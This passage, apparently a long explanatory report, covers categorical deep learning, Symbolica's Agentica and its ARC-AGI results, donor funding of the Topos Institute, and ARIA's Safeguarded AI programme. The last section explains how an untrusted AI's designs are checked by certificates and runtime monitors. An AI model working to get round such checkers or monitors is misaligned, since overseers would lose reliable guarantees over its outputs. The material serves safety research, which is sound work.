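Symmetries are reversible, but many steps in a computation are not. A program that adds up a list can't recover the list from the total. For cases like this, Gavranović and colleagues drop η, μ and the two rules and keep only the functor, the part that turns one set into another. For lists of items from a set A, it is:

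F(X) = 1 + A × X

An element of F(X) is either a marker meaning "empty" or an item paired with an element of X. An algebra therefore needs a starting value r₀ for the marker and a function r₁ that combines an item with an element of X. Lists form one such algebra, in which r₀ is the empty list and r₁ adds an item to the front.

An arrow from lists to any other algebra is a function f that obeys two equations:

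- f(empty list) = r₀
- f(h followed by t) = r₁(h, f(t)), where h is the first item and t is the rest of the list

Programmers call this function a fold. If r₀ is 0 and r₁ is addition, the fold adds up the list. Each choice of r₀ and r₁ gives exactly one fold.

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence item by item and updates a running state, so it is a fold whose r₀ and r₁ depend on adjustable weights. To include the weights, Gavranović and colleagues use a construction called Para, which also appears in the foundational paper on categorical cybernetics. An arrow from A to B in Para is a set of weights P together with a function P × A → B. Composing two of these arrows keeps both sets of weights.

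Para also has arrows between arrows, which change one set of weights into another. The most important one here is the copying function, which sends p to (p, p). The theory uses it to express weight sharing, by making a network's two separate sets of weights equal.

### Folding a list of three items

Take the list [4, 1, 3] and a very simple network whose state is one number. Its weights are u, v and b. The starting state is b, and at each item the new state is u × item + v × old state. A realistic network would have a larger state and a non-linear step, both of which the definition allows. With u = 1, v = 2 and b = 1, the fold gives:

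| Part of the list | Calculation | State |
|---|---|---|
| [] | b | 1 |
| [3] | 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 | 5 |
| [1, 3] | 1 × 1 + 2 × 5 | 11 |
| [4, 1, 3] | 1 × 4 + 2 × 11 | 26 |

The fold starts at the end of the list, so a network that had to process a text in order would need the list reversed.

Weight sharing reduces this network's weights from seven (three values of u, three of v and one of b) to three, and the same three work for a list of any length.

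The second fold equation shows why the weights have to match. On the right-hand side, the network folds [1, 3] and then applies its update rule once more to the 4. If v were 3 in that last step only, the result would be 4 + 3 × 11 = 37. The left-hand side folds the whole list with one set of weights and gives 26. The two sides agree when the last step uses the same weights as the others.

When we treat the network as a lens, copying also has a simple backward part, which adds up the feedback from the copies. When v = 2 and b = 1, the output is 18u + 8. The first item contributes 4 of the 18, the second 2 and the third 12. Raising u from 1 to 1.1 therefore raises the output from 26 to 27.8.

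### What the paper proves

The main theorem concerns "lax" algebras, for which the two sides of an equation only have to match after a change of weights. Gavranović and colleagues prove that the weights of a lax algebra of one of their monads always come with ways to copy and discard them that obey standard laws. For ordinary sets, the only copying function that obeys those laws sends p to (p, p). Weight sharing therefore follows from the definition, without a separate rule.

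The general link between the two halves of the theory still rests on the conjecture that the update rules of recurrent and similar networks correspond exactly to the full networks they generate. The main text presents these networks as lax algebras of monads without this caveat. The individual examples are better supported, because Gavranović and colleagues worked out directly how recurrent networks, tree-shaped networks and a few others unroll.

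In the rest of the paper, Gavranović and colleagues hope that the theory will guide the design of new architectures. They propose networks that can learn only "well-typed" functions, so that a network for writing code couldn't confuse a number with a piece of text. They also call this approach the right path to "verifiable AI". They report no experiments and don't show that a network designed this way would learn better than a transformer.

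Gavranović and colleagues show that geometric deep learning is a special case of a more general theory, but greater generality doesn't necessarily produce better networks. VentureBeat therefore overstated the result when it reported that the paper had shown how Symbolica's approach could "supersede" geometric deep learning.

The argument for trying was reasonable. In the comments on Baez's post, Gavranović wrote that transformers learn some symmetries from data but fail on some tasks with recursive structure. A network with that structure built in might need far fewer examples. But when a reader asked in June 2025 which concrete machine-learning problems categories were solving, Baez answered that he thought category theory was better at abstract problems.

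### Hiring and falling out

By April 2024 Symbolica was advertising six more research jobs in Britain and Australia. Its job posting *Senior Category Theory Scientist* lists writing code and proving theorems as the goals. Dominic Verity, a category theorist at Macquarie University in Sydney, had joined as "director of symbolics" by late May, as Baez noted in the forum thread *Category Theory* (2024). In *Category Theory / Type Theory / Machine Learning research posts at Symbolica* (2024), Verity invited colleagues to help build models with "an interpretable and verifiable logic". Neil Ghani joined from Strathclyde.

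In February 2025 Baez told the story as "a cautionary tale". He wrote that Morgan was never fully convinced by category theory and still wanted to pursue hypergraphs. After continued disagreements, Morgan fired some of the theorists and had one of them "summarily removed from his office", while another resigned. Baez warned that people whose idea raises a lot of money for someone else may then lose their jobs.

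This is a second-hand account from one side. Baez did not name the people who left, and said nondisclosure agreements stop them from talking publicly about what happened. He also said that many of the category theorists working on AI are his friends. Nobody replied on Symbolica's behalf in the comments on his post.

Still, the account is plausible. Gavranović and Lessard had publicly called the hypergraph approach unviable ten months earlier, so if Morgan still believed in it, a conflict was likely. Ghani was working with the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification by the time Baez wrote. Verity's *Curriculum Vitae* lists current posts at two Australian universities and none at Symbolica. These moves confirm that people left, but not why. Lessard stayed until October 2025, so the theorists did not all leave at once.

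### What Symbolica makes now

Symbolica's blog posts from December 2025 to March 2026 are about Agentica, its software for AI agents. An Agentica agent is a language model with a running Python session, in which it can execute code, store data and call functions. It can start other agents and hand them part of the work. The developer kit is open source. Agentica Beta, launched in March 2026, is for people who don't program. They describe a task in plain English, connect their tools and leave the agent running.

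None of the posts has category theory in its title, and the technical account of Agentica describes ordinary programming tools. Agentica checks types, as does a lot of other software. Symbolica's *Talent Sourcer*, an advertisement that was online in January 2026, still calls the company a lab "pioneering the application of category theory". Symbolica may be doing categorical research in private, but it doesn't seem to have released any of the new models that Morgan promised in 2024. Agentica runs on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the kind he had planned to replace.

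The company has published good results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Agentica's agents write the rule as a Python function and test it on the examples. In Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026), they had two attempts at each of the 120 public tasks, with up to nine extra agents per attempt:

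| Model | Score alone | Score with Agentica | Cost per task alone | Cost per task with Agentica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.03% | 85.28% | $3.81 | $6.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.33% | 70.27% | $2.05 | $5.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.15% | 49.58% | $1.37 | $10.40 |

In Symbolica's chart, GPT-5.2 alone scores 59.81%, but on only 107 of the tasks. Agentica eliminated about 30% of the failures for both Claude models and 36% for GPT-5.2, at a much higher cost per task. The tasks are public, so the developers could look at them while building the agent. A test on hidden tasks would be stronger evidence.

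A month later, Symbolica tried ARC-AGI-3, in which a player must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports an "unverified" score of 36.08% on the public games, at a cost of $1,005. The agent, running on Opus 4.6, passed 113 of 182 levels and finished seven of the 25 games. Opus 4.6 on its own scored about 0.25% and cost $8,900.

This result was more controversial. In the Hacker News discussion *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, lairv pointed out that it didn't qualify for the official leaderboard because of the extra software around the model. The developers had reportedly said this software wasn't specific to the test. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, disagreed after reading the prompts and called the software "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific". If he is right, the score is weak evidence for Symbolica's claim that Agentica offers a general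 strategy for reasoning.

Others soon overtook it. In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported that its own agent software had raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model scored 62.7% on hidden games with the organisers' standard software. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that scored more than 97% on ARC-AGI-3 and more than 90% on ARC-AGI-2.

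## How did AI safety researchers and donors come to support applied category theory?

Donors who worry about the risks of AI began to fund applied category theory in 2020, more than three years before Symbolica announced that it had raised $31 million. Nearly all of the donors' money for the field seems to have gone to the Topos Institute, which had links with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) from the start. At a joint meeting in 2021, safety researchers and category theorists found plenty to talk about but had trouble helping each other. The donations continued anyway, possibly because of a few enthusiasts.

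### A MIRI researcher on the first board

Edward Kmett, the MIRI researcher on Topos's first board, also donated to the institute. The Topos Institute's spring 2021 report credits MIRI with "in-kind support and collaboration" in the research on connected intelligence that the US Air Force was funding. The report describes precise and controllable models as a way to protect society, and "even humanity's continued existence", from errors in large computer systems.

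MIRI's interest came from agent foundations, theoretical research on what agents, goals and abstractions are. In *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary*, Hirsh explains that safety researchers constantly use concepts like agency, intelligence and control, but nobody has good mathematical definitions of them. Hirsh says category theory might help because it describes things by their relations to other things and doesn't have to reduce them to numbers. Control, for example, is a relation between a controller and its surroundings.

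### Six mornings in May

Conversations between researchers at MIRI and Topos led to the summit "Finding the Right Abstractions". Spivak organised it with two safety researchers, Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley, and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI. The Long-Term Future Fund, then part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, paid for the summit. The fund mostly supports individuals working on risks from AI. Hirsh does not say how much it gave.

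The participants met online from 10am to 1pm, California time, two days a week for three weeks. They used Gather, a program in which people move around a map and talk to whoever is nearby. The safety researchers came from MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. The category theorists came from Topos and four universities. There were 14 short lectures, and one group kept talking for more than five hours after the day's last lecture.

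The organisers also sent round a recorded conversation about where category theory might help with AI safety. The speakers were Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds much AI safety research, and David Dalrymple, who later became director of Safeguarded AI, according to Baez's *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025).

### What each side brought

Garrabrant gave the lecture with the clearest mathematical result. Statisticians can often see that two things are related without knowing which affects the other. Judea Pearl's theory of causation sometimes gives the answer, but its users have to choose their variables first. In Garrabrant's theory of finite factored sets, choosing the variables is part of the problem. Factoring a set means describing each element as a combination of separate choices. For example, a set of 12 meals can be factored into a choice of three starters and a choice of four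 main courses.

For example, suppose a noisy line carries 1s and 0s between two offices, A and B. We have the records from both ends but don't know which office was sending:

| Digit at A | Digit at B | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 72% |
| 1 | 0 | 8% |
| 0 | 0 | 18% |
| 0 | 1 | 2% |

The records disagree in 8 of the 80 cases where A has a 1 and in 2 of the 20 where A has a 0, a rate of 10% in both groups. But they disagree in about 3% of the cases where B has a 1 and 31% of those where B has a 0. The errors are therefore independent of A's digit but not of B's. This makes sense if A's digit and the error arose separately and together produced B's digit, so A was the sender.

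We couldn't tell the direction of cause from the two digits alone, because a model with an arrow from B to A can reproduce the same table. We also have to treat whether the digits match as a variable. The conclusion depends on the independence not being a coincidence, but it is still surprising that we can infer the direction of cause from a table like this.

John Wentworth, another safety researcher, proposed that an abstraction is the information about a system that still matters far away from it. The path of each molecule in a gas affects its neighbours, but only a few facts about the gas, such as its temperature, matter to someone across the room. Owen Cotton-Barratt asked whether truth has a structure that people could use to build truthful AI. Critch's lecture was less mathematical and was about how to ensure that the teams behind AI breakthroughs have thought about the risks.

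The category theorists mostly talked about how systems interact. Sophie Libkind of Topos combined two kinds of interaction in one theory. Machines send outputs to each other's inputs, like the thermostat and the room, while "resource sharers" affect each other by changing something they share, as infection and vaccination both change the number of susceptible people. John Baez argued for treating intelligences as open systems. A Turing machine, the standard model of a computer, gets one input and then runs by itself, but phones, animals and ecosystems keep receiving new inputs.

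David Jaz Myers compared three views of what is real. In the most flexible view, people can have several models of the world that don't match, and a good theory includes rules for handling the differences between those models. Toby Smithe used what he called statistical games to ask what it means for something to have a point of view or to act.

### "Heckled in this way"

Joseph Hirsh, a category theorist who recorded the summit for Topos, thought it had been very successful at bringing the two groups together. But he noticed that when a safety researcher suggested a way to approach a problem, a category theorist tended to question the concept behind it.

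One person wanted to control AI to prevent a catastrophe, and another responded by asking whether a thermostat controls a room's temperature or is controlled by it. Someone else brought up the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that harms everyone by pursuing a trivial goal, and was asked whether a large company that maximises profits is already one.

Hirsh sympathised with the category theorists, but he could see why it was frustrating to be "heckled in this way" while trying to solve an important problem. In most of the conversations he heard, the category theorists questioned the concepts but made no explicit attempt to go on to provide tools.

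He found a possible answer in the lectures and the history of mathematics. Bertrand Russell had discovered that letting every description define a set leads to a contradiction. The set of all sets that don't contain themselves would contain itself if and only if it didn't. One solution was to allow only certain ways of building new sets from old ones. Hirsh suggested doing something similar for truth, intelligence and control. Researchers would work out what structure each idea needs to make sense, instead of assuming that it makes sense everywhere.

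This is a sensible research programme, but Hirsh's evidence for it is thin. He cites four lectures, by Garrabrant, Spivak, Baez and Smithe. By his account, only Garrabrant's presented a problem that had already been solved this way, and Garrabrant was one of the safety researchers. The comparison with Russell is also limited, because someone who wants to keep an AI under control isn't usually stuck on a contradiction, and a better definition of control wouldn't tell them how to keep it.

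Hirsh proposed another summit, "Testing the Right Abstractions", where people from both fields would apply some of these ideas to see whether they worked. It does not appear to have taken place, at least under that name.

### How the S-Process turns opinions into money

Most donations to Topos have come through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which collects applications and organises their evaluation for a few wealthy donors, mainly Tallinn. Its usual method is the S-Process, short for "simulation process".

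Evaluators first judge how useful money would be to each applicant. In the second half of 2021, they set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve in between. The donors make similar judgements about how far to trust each evaluator. A program then goes through the evaluators in turn, giving money on each one's behalf to the applicant where that evaluator thinks the next dollar would do the most good (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The evaluators discuss the results and change their scores before the final run, and the donors can adjust the amounts at the end.

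Suppose one evaluator values the first dollar given to a mathematics institute at 10, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $200,000. This evaluator's other options are all worth 5 per dollar, so the program gives the institute money on their behalf until the next dollar is worth only 5, which happens at $100,000. Five other evaluators value the institute's first dollar at only 4 and also have other options worth 5, so they give it nothing. They can't cancel the first evaluator's choice, so the institute still gets $100,000.

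If the program averaged the six scores instead, the first dollar would be worth (10 + 5 × 4) / 6 = 5. That is no better than the other options, so the institute would probably get nothing. The fund prefers to support things that at least one person is excited about, and warns readers not to treat its recommendations as the group's average opinion.

Applicants also get larger grants if they can plausibly use more money. If the enthusiast thought the institute could use up to $400,000, the line would fall to 5 at $200,000 and the grant would double, even though the enthusiast valued the first dollar no more than before.

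### What Topos received

The earliest grants came before the summit. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists "conditional support" for Topos from Tallinn and Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. Together they offered $295,000, equal to almost a fifth of the $1.6 million Topos had raised by spring 2021.

Topos isn't on the list in the fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), which covers the months around the summit. Its largest single recommendation came soon afterwards, in the fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021):

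| Period | Route | Amount | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2020 | S-Process | $295,000 | $151,000 from Tallinn and $144,000 from McCaleb |
| Second half of 2021 | S-Process | $450,000 | From Tallinn |
| Second half of 2023 | Speculation grant | $70,000 | The S-Process recommended only $4,000 |
| 2024 | Initiative Committee | $400,000 | $300,000 of it for CatColab |
| 2024 | S-Process | $213,000 | Includes a $120,000 speculation grant |
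| 2025 | S-Process | $220,000 | Includes a $30,000 speculation grant and a $20,000 matching pledge |

A speculation grant is money that an applicant gets before the evaluators finish. The fund normally deducts it from the final amount, but Topos's 2023 speculation grant was larger than the recommended amount, so Topos kept all of it. The 2025 matching pledge was conditional on Topos raising the same amount from other donors by 30 September 2026.

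The entries total $1,648,000, and there may have been other grants in 2022 and early 2023. According to the grants database Granted AI, the fund planned a main round of $14–28 million for 2026, with results due in the autumn. It isn't clear whether Topos is among the recipients.

The biggest contribution in 2024 came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee*, which gave Topos nearly twice as much as the S-Process did. Most of the money was for CatColab, Topos's modelling website. The committee looks for projects itself and doesn't invite applications. Its discussions include Tallinn, the fund's advisers Critch and Eric Rogstad, and two to five anonymous voters.

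### How many evaluators wanted to fund Topos?

Since 2024, the evaluators have worked in three tracks, with six in the Main Track and three each in the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. A simulated evaluator, the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", uses the average of everyone's scores. Applicants who have received a speculation grant can get money from any track, so Topos didn't need a project about freedom to get money from the Freedom Track.

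The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $213,000 for Topos, all of it from the Freedom Track and none from the Main Track, the Fairness Track or the simulated evaluator. This was the Freedom Track's third-largest recommendation, after those for two organisations that work on AI forecasting and policy for global risks, and almost four times MIRI's total of $54,000.

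The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) has a similar split for Topos. The same round included other theoretical research, and an organisation then known as PIBBSS that runs fellowships for new safety researchers:

| Recipient in 2025 | Main Track | Freedom Track | Simulated average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topos Institute | $7,000 | $211,000 | $2,000 | $220,000 |
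| John Wentworth's research | $108,000 | $120,000 | $30,000 | $258,000 |
| Eisenstat Research Program | $251,000 | $195,000 | $147,000 | $593,000 |
| PIBBSS | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $1,014,000 |

The Fairness Track funded none of them. Topos received nearly the same amount as in 2024, but its share of the Freedom Track's money fell from about 6.5% to 1.5% because the track had much more to give away.

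These figures suggest that Topos had one or two strong supporters and little wider backing. The Main Track evaluators didn't object to abstract research in general, since they supported Wentworth and the Eisenstat programme. But a small figure doesn't prove that an evaluator thought the work was worthless, because further funding is less valuable once another track has given an applicant most of what it can use. PIBBSS had an even more uneven split than Topos. The fund also cautions that evaluators paid little attention to the boundaries between tracks in 2025. No evaluator publicly objected to funding Topos in either year, though some publicly objected to funding a few other applicants.

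### One evaluator's reasons

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, was one of the three Freedom Track evaluators in both years. The fund doesn't publish each evaluator's share, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money for Topos was due to him. But he had also been an evaluator in late 2021, when he published a long account of his decisions.

Mowshowitz thought that many of that year's AI safety applicants were avoiding the hard part of the problem. He was "excited to fund" Topos because its people had "strong mathematical chops" and were working on difficult problems they believed were the important ones. He would not have chosen many details of their approach, and he noted that they didn't share his or Tallinn's view of the danger from highly capable AI. Everyone he consulted thought well of them. He later regretted not giving them more, and blamed the default shape of the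 curves and Topos's request for "a reasonable amount of money".

So Mowshowitz was betting on capable people, and he didn't point to any theorem or program that had made AI safer. Betting on people can be a good way to fund basic research, where it's hard to know in advance what will be useful. But it makes the $450,000 better evidence of Topos's reputation than of its results.

Money was unusually plentiful in 2021, too. Mowshowitz recalled that any one evaluator, given the whole budget, would have returned a substantial part of it. By the time he wrote *The Big Nonprofits Post*, his guide for donors, he thought many good organisations were short of funds. Topos therefore faced stronger competition for its $213,000 in 2024 than for the larger sum three years earlier.

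Mowshowitz also worried that the process favoured people the evaluators already knew. Topos was well connected. Critch had helped organise the summit, was an adviser to the fund and took part in the committee that gave Topos $400,000. Rogstad, the other adviser, had been an evaluator in 2020. Oliver Habryka was an evaluator in 2020 and 2021, and by July 2021 was also helping to run the Long-Term Future Fund, which had paid for the summit.

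Tallinn supported that fund as well. *July 2021*, a report on its grants by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021), mentions a recent $675,000 from him. The money probably came too late for the summit, because the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) describes a pending application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Support from several of these bodies isn't the same as several independent endorsements, though some overlap is hard to avoid in a field this small, and knowing the researchers can help a donor judge difficult mathematics.

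### Did anyone else benefit?

The CyberCat Institute, the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification (GLAIVE) and the Applied Category Theory conferences do not appear on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's lists for 2024 or 2025, or among the Initiative Committee's grants. It's unclear whether any of them applied. CyberCat registered as a non-profit and GLAIVE became a company only in 2024, so neither had much time to build a reputation with these donors. The Long-Term Future Fund could have supported individual researchers without a public record, because recipients can opt out of its reports.

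The conferences may have benefited indirectly from Tallinn's grants to Topos. Most of those grants were for general support, which Topos could spend as it liked, and it has sponsored both the conference and the Adjoint School.

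## How is category theory meant to make AI safer in the Safeguarded AI programme?

In Safeguarded AI, category theorists have the specific job of designing a mathematical language in which people and AI systems can describe part of the world, write down what must not happen there, and prove that a proposed design satisfies those restrictions. The donations to Topos, by contrast, were partly a bet on capable people, and Symbolica hoped to build a new kind of AI.

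The AI that proposes the design can be an ordinary neural network whose workings nobody understands. John Baez compared the plan to a box that can hold a powerful genie. In the comments on *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, he explained that David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, was trying to design the box, not the genie.

### From a model to a checked design

Developers usually test an AI system on a finite set of prompts, or ask skilled users to make it misbehave. These tests can reveal failures, but ARIA's original plan for the programme notes that finding none gives little confidence about how the system will respond to prompts nobody tried.

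*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) makes a similar point about self-driving cars. A car that covers a million miles without help probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. The paper's 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and two people who have directed Safeguarded AI, Dalrymple and Nora Ammann.

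Their alternative, which the programme adopted, works roughly like this:

1. People and AI systems together write a world model, a mathematical description of the surroundings in which the design will operate.
2. They also write a specification, which states what counts as acceptable in that world.
3. An AI searches for a design, such as a controller, and for a certificate that the design meets the specification.
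4. A small program that people can trust checks the certificate.
5. Once the controller is running, a monitor compares events with the world model and can hand over to a simpler backup controller.

Suppose an AI is asked to design a controller for a water tank on the roof of a block of flats. In the world model, the tank starts with 50 litres and the residents draw between 2 and 5 litres a minute. The specification is that the tank must always hold between 10 and 100 litres. The AI proposes a controller that adds 6 litres a minute when the tank holds less than 50 litres, and 1 litre a minute otherwise. As its certificate, the AI gives a narrower range, 46 to 54 litres, and claims the level will never leave it.

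The checker has to confirm that the starting level is inside the narrow range, that the narrow range is inside the permitted one, and that the level can't leave the narrow range in a single minute. Below 50 litres, the tank gains between 1 and 4 litres a minute, so a level between 46 and 50 ends up between 47 and 54. At 50 litres or above, it loses between 1 and 4, so a level between 50 and 54 ends up between 46 and 53.

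This calculation covers every possible sequence of demands for as long as the tank operates, which no amount of testing could do. Finding a certificate for a complicated controller may take a very long search, but checking one is usually far easier. The AI that finds the certificate doesn't have to be trusted, because a false certificate would fail the check.

The tank model sets limits on the residents' demand but assigns no probabilities to it, a situation called Knightian uncertainty. The programme wants a language that can also handle ordinary probabilities, such as the chance that a pump fails. One of ARIA's example specifications limits the probability that a controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing.

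Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Scale | An intermediate level | The top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0–5 | Level 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | No model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | 0–7 | Level 3: hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Everything that people might want, in all contexts |
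| Verifier | 0–10 | Level 4: a program that keeps inventing new inputs to trip up the AI | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. A level 8 verifier can at least calculate how much it has left unchecked.

### Why one language, and why category theory?

A single kind of mathematics can rarely describe a real system. In a power grid, the voltages follow differential equations. Engineers might model line failures as a Markov process, in which the probability of what happens next depends only on the present state. They might use a Petri net to model how repair crews use vehicles and spare parts. A neural network may decide which power stations to run. A safety proof for the grid has to cover all of these at once, because a broken line changes the voltages, which affect the neural network's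 decisions.

In its 2026 plan, ARIA argues that choosing any one existing modelling language would limit what people could use the tools for. It wants a common "substrate" in which experts can define whichever language suits their problem. This would also reduce the number of translators programmers would have to write. Connecting 20 languages directly would take 190 translators, one for each pair, but connecting each language to a common one would take only 20.

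Neural networks are fairly easy to include in the language because, mathematically, a network is a continuous function. The difficulty is their size, so the language also has to record each network's internal structure in a form that programs can store and analyse efficiently.

ARIA is betting on category theory because Petri nets, electronic circuits and the syntax trees of computer programs are all diagrams in the categorical sense, meaning collections of objects related by specific rules. At its most ambitious, ARIA hopes for something like the relational model that Edgar Codd introduced in 1970, which became the basis for most databases. Baez's simpler explanation is that software built on general abstract mathematics is more flexible and easier to verify.

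The bet on a common language is reasonable, but drawing two systems as diagrams doesn't by itself prove anything about either of them. The language is useful only if researchers can prove a theorem once and then apply it to many kinds of system. Matteo Capucci, who works on the programme, called the work "next-gen control theory" in a comment on Baez's post. He said that much of it combines existing methods, and he thought the innovation was mostly in doing all of it at once.

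### The double operadic theory of systems

The main attempt at such a common theory is the double operadic theory of systems (DOTS). Libkind and Myers (2025), in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, don't try to define what a system is. They argue that people with different problems need different definitions, and instead set out what any useful definition must come with. The room and thermostat from Topos's work on polynomial functors show the main ingredients:

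| Ingredient | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | Something that can be part of a larger whole | The room, with its rule for warming and cooling |
| Interface | Everything about a system that its surroundings can see or affect | The room shows a temperature and accepts "on" or "off" |
| Interaction | A way of joining interfaces | Each one's display goes to the other's input |
| Map | A comparison between two systems | A detailed model of the room and a simpler one |

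A double category has two kinds of arrow, and DOTS uses one kind for interactions and the other for maps. A system s with interface I is an arrow from a blank starting point to I. An interaction w is an arrow from I to a new interface J. Composing them gives w∘s, the joined system, which has interface J. To join two systems, we first place them side by side, unconnected, to form a single system with a combined interface. We then compose that system with the interaction that wires them together.

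Maps are the main addition to earlier theories that focused on wiring. They can express much of what we want to know about a system. For example, a clock's state might count 0, 1, 2 and so on. A map from the clock to the room assigns a temperature to each tick, and by definition, those temperatures must follow the room's rule. So each map from the clock is one possible history of the room. A map to the room from a system that never changes identifies a steady state of the room.

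Double categories also have squares, which connect the two kinds of arrow. A square shows that a comparison of interfaces is compatible with a way of joining them. Given a suitable square, maps between the parts combine into a map between the wholes, so facts about the whole follow from facts about the parts. Libkind and Myers call such a result a compositionality theorem.

How much we learn about the whole depends on what we recorded about the parts. The room has no steady state under either input, so the room and thermostat together have none. But a list of steady states doesn't show that the pair repeats itself every six steps. For that we need to know how each part responds to a changing input. Libkind and Myers accept that we can't always work out everything about the whole from its parts, and suggest studying the difference between how the whole behaves and what we can work out from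 the parts.

Libkind and Myers apply the theory to systems that join in different ways. Differential equations and machines with inputs and outputs join through lenses. Petri nets and stock and flow diagrams join at the pieces they have in common. Other systems join by sharing variables, as two connected pipes share a pressure. Each way of joining has a general recipe, which they call a doctrine, that produces a whole theory of systems from a small amount of data.

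Other mathematicians are already using the framework. *Clock systems for stochastic and non-deterministic categorical systems theories* (2026) covers systems that involve chance or have several possible next steps, which the programme needs to handle. *Twisted double functors and loosely discrete opfibrations* (2026), which Myers co-wrote, describes the same structures in another way and traces the central idea to his 2021 work, which predates Safeguarded AI.

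### Adding up failures

Suppose a sensor measures the temperature of a heated tank and a controller sets the heat. In any hour, the sensor fails with probability at most 0.001 and the controller with probability at most 0.002, whatever the other one does. Then the probability that at least one fails in that hour is at most 0.001 + 0.002 = 0.003.

In 10,000 typical hours, the sensor fails in at most 10 and the controller in at most 20, so at most 30 hours, or 0.003 of the total, have any failure. This limit holds whether or not the failures are independent, and an engineer can calculate it without looking inside either part. If both parts failed as often as their limits allow, the probability of a failure in a given hour would be 0.002998 with independent failures, and 0.002 if the sensor failed only when the controller did.

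Now suppose that the sensor's maker tested it only below 60 degrees, so its figure assumes that the controller is working normally. The controller's figure likewise assumes accurate readings. Each part now depends on the other, and the 10,000 hours could look like this:

| | Controller works | Controller fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor works | 5,000 hours | 0 hours |
| Sensor fails | 0 hours | 5,000 hours |

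In half the hours, the reading drifts a little too low, the controller adds too much heat, and the heat ruins the sensor. But in the hours when the controller works, the sensor never fails, so the sensor's figure of 0.001 is correct. The controller's figure of 0.002 is correct for the same reason. Yet the pair fails half the time, so the limit of 0.003 does not hold.

The calculation works again if we consider which part fails first. Suppose that in at most 10 of the 10,000 hours, the sensor fails when the controller has worked normally until then, and that in at most 20, the controller fails when the sensor has worked normally until then. Every hour with a failure has a first failure, so there are at most 30 such hours and the limit of 0.003 holds again. These figures are harder to obtain, and the sensor in the table wouldn't meet the first condition, because its readings start to drift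 while the controller is still working normally.

### Checking the wiring

Computer scientists have used assume-guarantee reasoning for problems like this since the 1980s. Each part comes with an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee that holds as long as the assumption does. Capucci and Myers (2026) found in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* that lenses can express this method too.

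Their simplest case is a machine with an update function u, which takes a state s and an input i to the next state, and a view function v, which gives the output. Let φ say which states are safe, α which inputs we assume and γ which outputs we guarantee. The machine passes if two things are true:

- If φ(s) and α(i) hold, then φ(u(s, i)) holds, so a safe state and an acceptable input lead to another safe state.
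- If φ(s) holds, then γ(v(s)) holds, so a safe state produces an acceptable output.

These conditions have almost the same shape as the functions u and v, so Capucci and Myers treat a machine with its certificate as another lens, whose ends carry conditions as well as data. The wiring between machines is also a lens, so it needs a certificate too. That certificate must show that the parts' guarantees, together with what we assume about the outside world, imply every part's assumptions, and that the parts' guarantees imply the guarantee for the whole. If the parts and the wiring all have certificates, the composition rule for lenses gives a certificate for the whole.

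In the heated tank, the sensor assumes a temperature below 60 degrees and guarantees a reading within one degree of the truth. Suppose the controller assumes a reading within two degrees of the truth and guarantees a temperature below 55. Each guarantee is stronger than the other part's assumption, so the wiring passes the check. If both parts start in safe states, they stay safe. This reasoning isn't circular, because each part's next state depends only on the other's current output. If the controller could guarantee only a temperature below 70 degrees, the wiring would fail the check and the pair's safety would be unproven, though the pair might still be safe.

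Capucci and Myers also have a version for differential equations, which deals with whether a system settles down after a disturbance. An engineer can often check this with a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the system is from rest. If the function's value keeps falling, the system is stable.

Feedback can also upset this. Two machines on the same floor might each lose half of their vibration every second but pick up some of the other's. If both start with a vibration of 10 and each picks up 30% of the other's, the total falls from 20 to 16 after one second and to 12.8 after two. At 60%, the total rises to 22 and then to 24.2, even though either machine would settle down by itself. Capucci and Myers track this effect, which they call "slack". The slack adds up as more parts join, and the proof of stability works only while it remains smaller than the natural decay.

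The 2024 plan includes a question from the programme's first workshop, in December 2023, about whether a Grothendieck construction could turn safety proofs for the parts of a system into a proof for the whole. Capucci and Myers, both funded by ARIA, now have a positive answer for some important kinds of system. Their paper is about the algebra of certificates, and they leave software that would use it to future work. Their rule mainly covers stability and safe and unsafe states. They still want to develop the examples with probabilities, which calculations like the one that gave 0.003 would need.

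### Four of the theory projects

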